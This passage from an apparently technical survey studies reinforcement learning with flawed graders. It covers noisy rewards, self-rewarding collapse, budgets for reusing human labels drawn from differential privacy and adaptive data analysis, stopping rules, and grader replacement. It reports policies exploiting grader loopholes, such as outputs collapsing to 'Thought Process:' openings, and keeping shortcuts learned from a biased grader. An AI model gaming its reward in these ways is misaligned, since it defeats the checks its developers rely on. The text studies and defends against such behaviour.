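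Most of the optimistic results come from experiments with random errors. In one study in the survey, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and the model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang instead replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The policy can't use these errors as a general shortcut, but it learns the wrong answers. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

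The worst results come from grader errors that the policy can reliably trigger. When one grader accepted empty openings, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Error rates still matter within each kind of error, as the steady decline in Zhu and Kang's experiment shows. A high error rate can also be a rough warning that training will do harm. In one comparison in the survey, graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. But Lyu and colleagues' test of a grader with 97.9% accuracy shows that high accuracy isn't enough.

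Random errors can also be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though the factor J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without GRPO's clipping rule. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points in a short test, so part of the loss came from the training method. A KL penalty can also make the policy settle at a point that depends on J, in which case longer training wouldn't close the gap.

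Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a standard mathematics benchmark even with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's problems, since it could complete more than half of them when given only the first 60% of each. If a policy improves without any useful reward, its improvement with a noisy grader is weak evidence of how much noise training can tolerate.

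### Graders that learn alongside the policy

In the experiments so far, the grader stayed the same while the policy changed. In *self-rewarding* training, the policy supplies its own reward, so the grader changes along with the policy. A common method has the policy answer a question several times and rewards the responses that match the most frequent answer.

Rewarding the most common answer can work well at first, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a policy gives ten wrong answers to a question, two of which agree while the other eight are all different. The method wrongly rewards the two and correctly gives nothing to the eight, so 80% of the rewards are right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

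The same rule becomes much less accurate as training makes the rewarded answer more common. Once nine of the ten responses give the same wrong answer, only 10% of the rewards are right. In one run in the survey, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. On large training sets, every self-generated reward in that study eventually led to collapse, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

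In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers. They separately varied the size of the reward errors, their direction, and how closely the rewards followed the policy's confidence.

Larger errors slowed learning and, beyond a certain point, made it collapse. For errors of the same size, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Failing to reward a right answer weakens learning in the correct direction, while rewarding a wrong one also pushes the policy towards the mistake. When rewards closely followed the policy's confidence, they strengthened correct updates where its most common answer was right and incorrect updates where it was wrong.

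In ordinary self-rewarding training, the reward errors grew over time and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers, while the rewards stayed closely tied to the policy's confidence. A confident mistake therefore earned a high reward, which made the policy more confident in it.

Tan and colleagues weaken this loop by training several policies and basing the reward on all of their answers, so that one policy's confident mistake counts for less. Their method did 6.2% better than the best existing self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. But it can't correct a mistake that all the policies share. Gupta and Joshi report that even a few outside checks can help with such mistakes. In one study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

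Self-rewarding also makes any prediction from exposure unreliable. A developer can measure a pattern's false-positive rate f once if the grader is fixed, because only the pattern's frequency p changes during training. Under majority voting, f depends on p, since a wrong answer receives no reward while another answer is more common and the full reward once it is the most common. An answer with zero exposure before training can therefore still become dominant if random variation first makes it the most common answer in a few groups.

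## Budgets, stopping rules and the reuse of human audits

A developer who can't predict when a policy will start to exploit its grader can still set a *budget*, which is a limit fixed in advance on something measurable, and act when training reaches it. The most precise theory of budgets comes from differential privacy, and part of it applies directly to the human labels that developers use to check graders and policies.

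### Filters and odometers

The composition theorems for differential privacy let an analyst choose each step based on earlier results, but the number of steps and the ε of each one must be fixed before starting. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. No fixed ε describes this procedure, because it could take any number of steps.

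"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" defines two tools for tracking privacy loss when the number of steps and the privacy parameters of each step are chosen as the process runs. A *privacy filter* starts with a total budget and halts the process before the privacy loss exceeds it, except with a small probability δ. A *privacy odometer* has no preset limit. After every step it gives an upper bound on the loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these bounds are correct.

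Rogers and colleagues prove that either tool can be built by inserting the values of ε actually used into the basic composition theorem, which simply adds them up, but not by inserting them into the advanced one. The advanced theorem relies on positive and negative losses nearly cancelling, and its bound holds with high probability for a number of steps fixed in advance. An analyst who can stop at any time can wait until the loss happens to be unusually high. Similarly, someone who tosses a fair coin 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of finishing more than 2.33 standard deviations above the expected number of heads, but a much higher chance of being that many standard deviations above the expected number at some point along the way.

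A filter largely avoids this problem because its total is fixed, even though its steps are not. The filter that Rogers and colleagues built was looser than advanced composition by a constant factor. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that factor. Their filter adds up the squares of the ε values. If the sum is V, the total loss, apart from a failure probability of δ, is at most

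V/2 + √(2V ln(1/δ))

The analyst may take another step if this total would stay within the budget. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01, V is 1 and the total is 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the same as Rényi accounting gave for a comparable run planned in advance. Suppose that after 5,000 steps the analyst needs more accurate answers and doubles ε to 0.02. Each step then adds four times as much to V, so the remaining half of the budget allows 1,250 more steps.

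Odometers can't quite match advanced composition, because their bounds have to hold at every moment at once. Rogers and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable, but their odometer is worse by a factor of at most about √(ln ln n) for n records, which is about 1.6 for a million records.

*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) proves a simpler rule for Rényi divergences of a fixed order. These add up even if the analyst chooses them along the way, so the analyst only has to stop before their sum exceeds the budget. Feldman and Zrnic also give each record its own budget. In private training, a record with a short gradient reveals less than the clipping bound allows, so the software bases the amount it deducts from that record's budget on the gradient's actual length. When a record's budget runs out, the software drops that record and continues with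 the others.

A similar filter for a grader's bias would need a quantity for each round that bounds the harm to the policy. Bias certificates do not provide one, but such a quantity does exist for the repeated use of human labels.

### How human labels wear out

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions with answers that experts have checked, and uses them to score *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy saved during training. Each checkpoint's score is its average over the questions, from 0 to 1. For a single checkpoint chosen beforehand, this score is an unbiased estimate of its quality on questions of this kind. But if the developer scores 300 checkpoints and picks the best, that checkpoint's score is probably too high, because the choice favours checkpoints that were lucky on these particular questions.

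The same happens if the developer tries 300 versions of the grader's instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with 1,000 human verdicts. (Human verdicts on a policy's essays can be reused to check graders, but not to score later checkpoints, which write different essays.)

*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of such cases, in which the results of earlier analyses influence later ones on the same data. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that the average error of the selected score is at most

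bias ≤ s√(2I)

Here s is the spread of a single estimate. For the mean of n independent scores between 0 and 1, s is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.0158 for 1,000 labels. The term I is the *mutual information* between the choice and the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the chance errors in the scores. It is zero if the developer chooses without looking at the labels, and at most ln m nats for a choice among m options.

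The proof uses the same inequality as the KL bound on a policy's drift. If the whole audit were repeated many times with new questions, each checkpoint i would have one distribution of scores across all the audits and another across only the audits that select it. If the KL divergence between these two distributions is Kᵢ, the checkpoint's average score differs between them by at most s√(2Kᵢ). The average of Kᵢ, weighted by how often the audits select each checkpoint, is at most I. An average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average, so the average shift is at most s√(2I).

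For a choice among 300 checkpoints, I is at most ln 300, or 5.7 nats, so the bias is at most 0.053. The bias can come close to this limit. If every checkpoint answered half the questions correctly and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.045 too high on average. The bias is usually smaller because checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes. It is also smaller if one checkpoint is clearly the best. If 95% of repeated audits selected the same checkpoint, I would be at most 0.48 nats and the bias at most 0.016.

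Feedback during training can reveal much more information. Suppose that in each of 300 rounds the developer checks whether the score on the 1,000 questions has improved, and uses the answer to decide what to change next. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. Russo and Zou prove that these amounts add up over the rounds, so the total can reach 208 nats, which raises the bound to 0.32.

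They suggest treating I as a budget that the analyst sets in advance, based on the amount of data and the acceptable bias. To keep the bias below 0.05 with 1,000 labels, the budget is 0.05²/(2s²) = 5 nats, which is enough for seven yes-or-no answers. A developer who wanted 300 answers under the same bias limit would need about 42,000 labels.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes how harmless-looking questions can produce a large error. An analyst wants to predict a yes-or-no label from yes-or-no features, but all the data are random, so no rule can be right more than half the time on new records. The analyst asks how often each feature matches the label, keeps the features that match more than half the time, and predicts by majority vote among them. On 1,000 records, the vote appears to be right 55% of the time with about 100 features and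 67% of the time with about 1,000. In general, the error after k questions about n records grows as √(k/n) if later questions depend on earlier answers, but only as √((ln k)/n) if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance.

Using new labels for every question would remove this bias, but 1,000 labels spread over 300 rounds leave only three per round. Adding noise to the answers makes better use of the labels. If the scores are normally distributed with spread s, Russo and Zou show that an answer with added noise of standard deviation ω uses at most

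½ ln(1 + s²/ω²)

nats. With ω four times as large as s, or 0.063, each answer uses 0.03 nats. Then 300 answers use about 9 nats and limit the bias to 0.067, although each answer is too noisy to show small improvements. For a single choice at the end of training, the developer can instead pick at random from the 30 best checkpoints, which lowers the bound from 0.053 to 0.034. The limit then applies to the average overstatement of those 30 scores.

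### The reusable holdout

A developer can also conserve information by revealing the labels only when something is wrong. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, Thresholdout, that does this. The analyst can freely examine a training set, but only the algorithm can access a second set, the *holdout*.

For each question, the analyst asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with added noise and reduces a budget B by one. When B reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

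The noise makes the whole exchange differentially private for the holdout's records, which means it barely depends on any single record. Dwork and colleagues use the fact that such an analysis can't closely fit the chance features of a particular sample. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee also covers whatever the analyst does with the answers. The permitted number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size.

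Dwork and colleagues point out that an estimate from any other source can replace the training average. A developer could therefore use an AI grader's average, and the algorithm would compare it with human labels that only the algorithm can see. The budget would fall only when the two disagreed. In a one-sided version, it would fall only when the grader's average was too high.

In a simulation with random data, an ordinary holdout of 10,000 records made a useless classifier appear 63% accurate, while Thresholdout gave a valid estimate close to the true 50%. The researchers used less noise than their theorem requires because the theorem's constants are very large. With a budget of ten failed checks, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that all 300 answers are within 0.05 of the truth would take about 62 million labels.

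Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no, adds no noise, and stops after a set number of failed checks. Suppose a developer asks up to 300 times whether the grader still agrees with the human labels, and stops after the tenth "no". About 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of answers are possible, compared with 2³⁰⁰ if any number of checks could fail. The natural logarithm of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ is about 42, so the answers carry at most 42 nats of information, and Russo and Zou's formula limits the bias to 0.14. The table compares this with the other ways of using 1,000 labels.

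| Use of the labels | Information used, at most (nats) | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score one checkpoint chosen without them | 0 | 0 |
| Pick at random from the best 30 of 300 checkpoints | 2.3 | 0.034 |
| Pick the best of 300 checkpoints | 5.7 | 0.053 |
| Give 300 noisy scores | 9.1 | 0.067 |
| Answer 300 yes-or-no checks, stopping at the tenth "no" | 42 | 0.14 |
| Answer 300 yes-or-no checks without that limit | 208 | 0.32 |

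These limits cover only the bias from reusing the labels. They compare a score with the average that the same raters would give on a new sample of the same kind. If the raters overrate long answers, their new labels will have the same bias. Labels can also become outdated without being used, because the policy's responses change during training.

### Stopping rules for training

The simplest stopping rule ends training when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reaches a set limit. To choose the limit, the developer must know the spread σ of the grader's errors on the reference policy's responses, and must know that large errors are rare enough for the KL bound to hold. If σ is 0.05 and the developer accepts a rise of 0.05 in the average bias, the limit is 0.05²/(2σ²) = 0.5 nats. The information budget has the same formula because both come from the same inequality.

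When the policy reaches the limit, the developer can stop or return to an earlier checkpoint. To continue from the current policy, the developer can instead have people score a new sample of its responses, which measures the bias that has built up so far and gives a new value of σ. The developer can then measure further drift from the current policy, starting again at zero. Resetting the count without new human scores would only hide the earlier drift, and even with them the developer can miss a rare loophole.

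*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about when to stop training, based on the direction in which the policy moves. The paper studies problems with finitely many situations and actions, and represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The theorem requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward.

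At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. Once some frequencies reach zero, it has to turn and move along the boundary of the space, where each unit of movement earns less proxy reward. Let φ be the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ away from the movement. As long as this sum is below 90°, the true reward must be rising. The gain in proxy reward per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the condition becomes

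gain per unit of movement > sin θ × largest possible gain per unit

Training should stop when the gain falls below half of its largest possible value if θ = 30°, or below 87% of it if θ = 60°. If the gain per unit only falls during training, as it does when the policy always takes the steepest path, stopping there gives the best worst-case result.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of situations. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most would continue to rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

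If the true angle is larger than θ, the policy can end up as bad as it would without the rule. If the angle is smaller, training only stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from experts' judgements of the true reward. This would be difficult for a language model, because the angle depends on the rewards of all possible responses, including ones the reference policy almost never produces. The threshold sin θ matches the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, with cos θ in place of their correlation r. But they measure r only on the base policy's responses, which people can sample and score.

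When the stopping rule halts training, Karwowski and colleagues propose collecting more information about the true reward. If the new information reduces θ, training can resume.

The *self-internalization gap*, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced for training with rubrics, needs neither human labels nor a second grader. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The software then calculates how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

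gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

The gap is negative on average, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without seeing it.

In the four main runs with weak and strong graders, the gap correlated at 0.91–0.97 with the reward from the reference panel of three stronger models. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak graders, it peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed. The weak graders' own scores kept rising until the end or nearly so, so they gave no reason to stop.

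The gap can serve as a warning sign, but it doesn't provide a budget, because no quantity accumulates towards a limit and no theorem connects the gap to true reward. The peak is recognisable only after it has passed, to a developer who therefore has to save checkpoints and roll back to the best one. An error of 100 steps is also substantial when quality can peak as early as step 200, as it did in one medical run. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so it is unclear how much the timing varies between runs. The gap also can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things, because it measures progress towards that rubric.

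A developer who chooses a checkpoint by the gap, or by a KL limit, uses no information from the human labels. If those labels had no other influence on training, they can still provide an unbiased final score.

### Why a new grader does not undo the old one's effects

If a developer replaces the grader after a stopping rule shows that it is no longer reliable, the new grader affects only later updates. The old grader has already influenced the policy's weights, and that influence remains when training resumes.

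If a habit doesn't affect the new grader's scores, training with that grader gives the policy no incentive to drop it. For example, a policy that learned British spelling from a biased grader will tend to keep it under a grader that scores both spellings equally. A KL penalty towards the original reference policy would push the policy back towards its earlier spelling, but not if the developer also makes the current policy the new reference.

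Even a grader that penalises the habit may have little effect at first. Suppose a policy uses a worthless shortcut in 99.9% of its responses, and a new grader gives the shortcut a score of zero. In a group of 16 responses, there is a 98.4% chance that all of them use the shortcut, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO. With 32 groups per step, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only about one group every two steps contains a response without the shortcut. If the policy uses the shortcut in all but one in a million responses, such a group appears about once in 2,000 steps. The response without the shortcut must also earn a higher score, which is unlikely if the policy can no longer solve the task properly.

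If the new grader shares the old one's weakness, the policy may exploit it sooner than an untrained policy would. For example, if training with the old grader raised a pattern from 0.1% to 2% of responses, the pattern starts with 20 times the exposure under the new grader. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exposure predicted when exploitation began.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes whatever the policy learned after that point, but the developer has to repeat the training. The developer may have to go back further than the first visible sign of trouble, because a grader can reward a pattern hundreds of times before the policy begins to exploit it. If training resumes with the same grader, the policy is likely to learn the same habit again, so the developer also has to change the grader.
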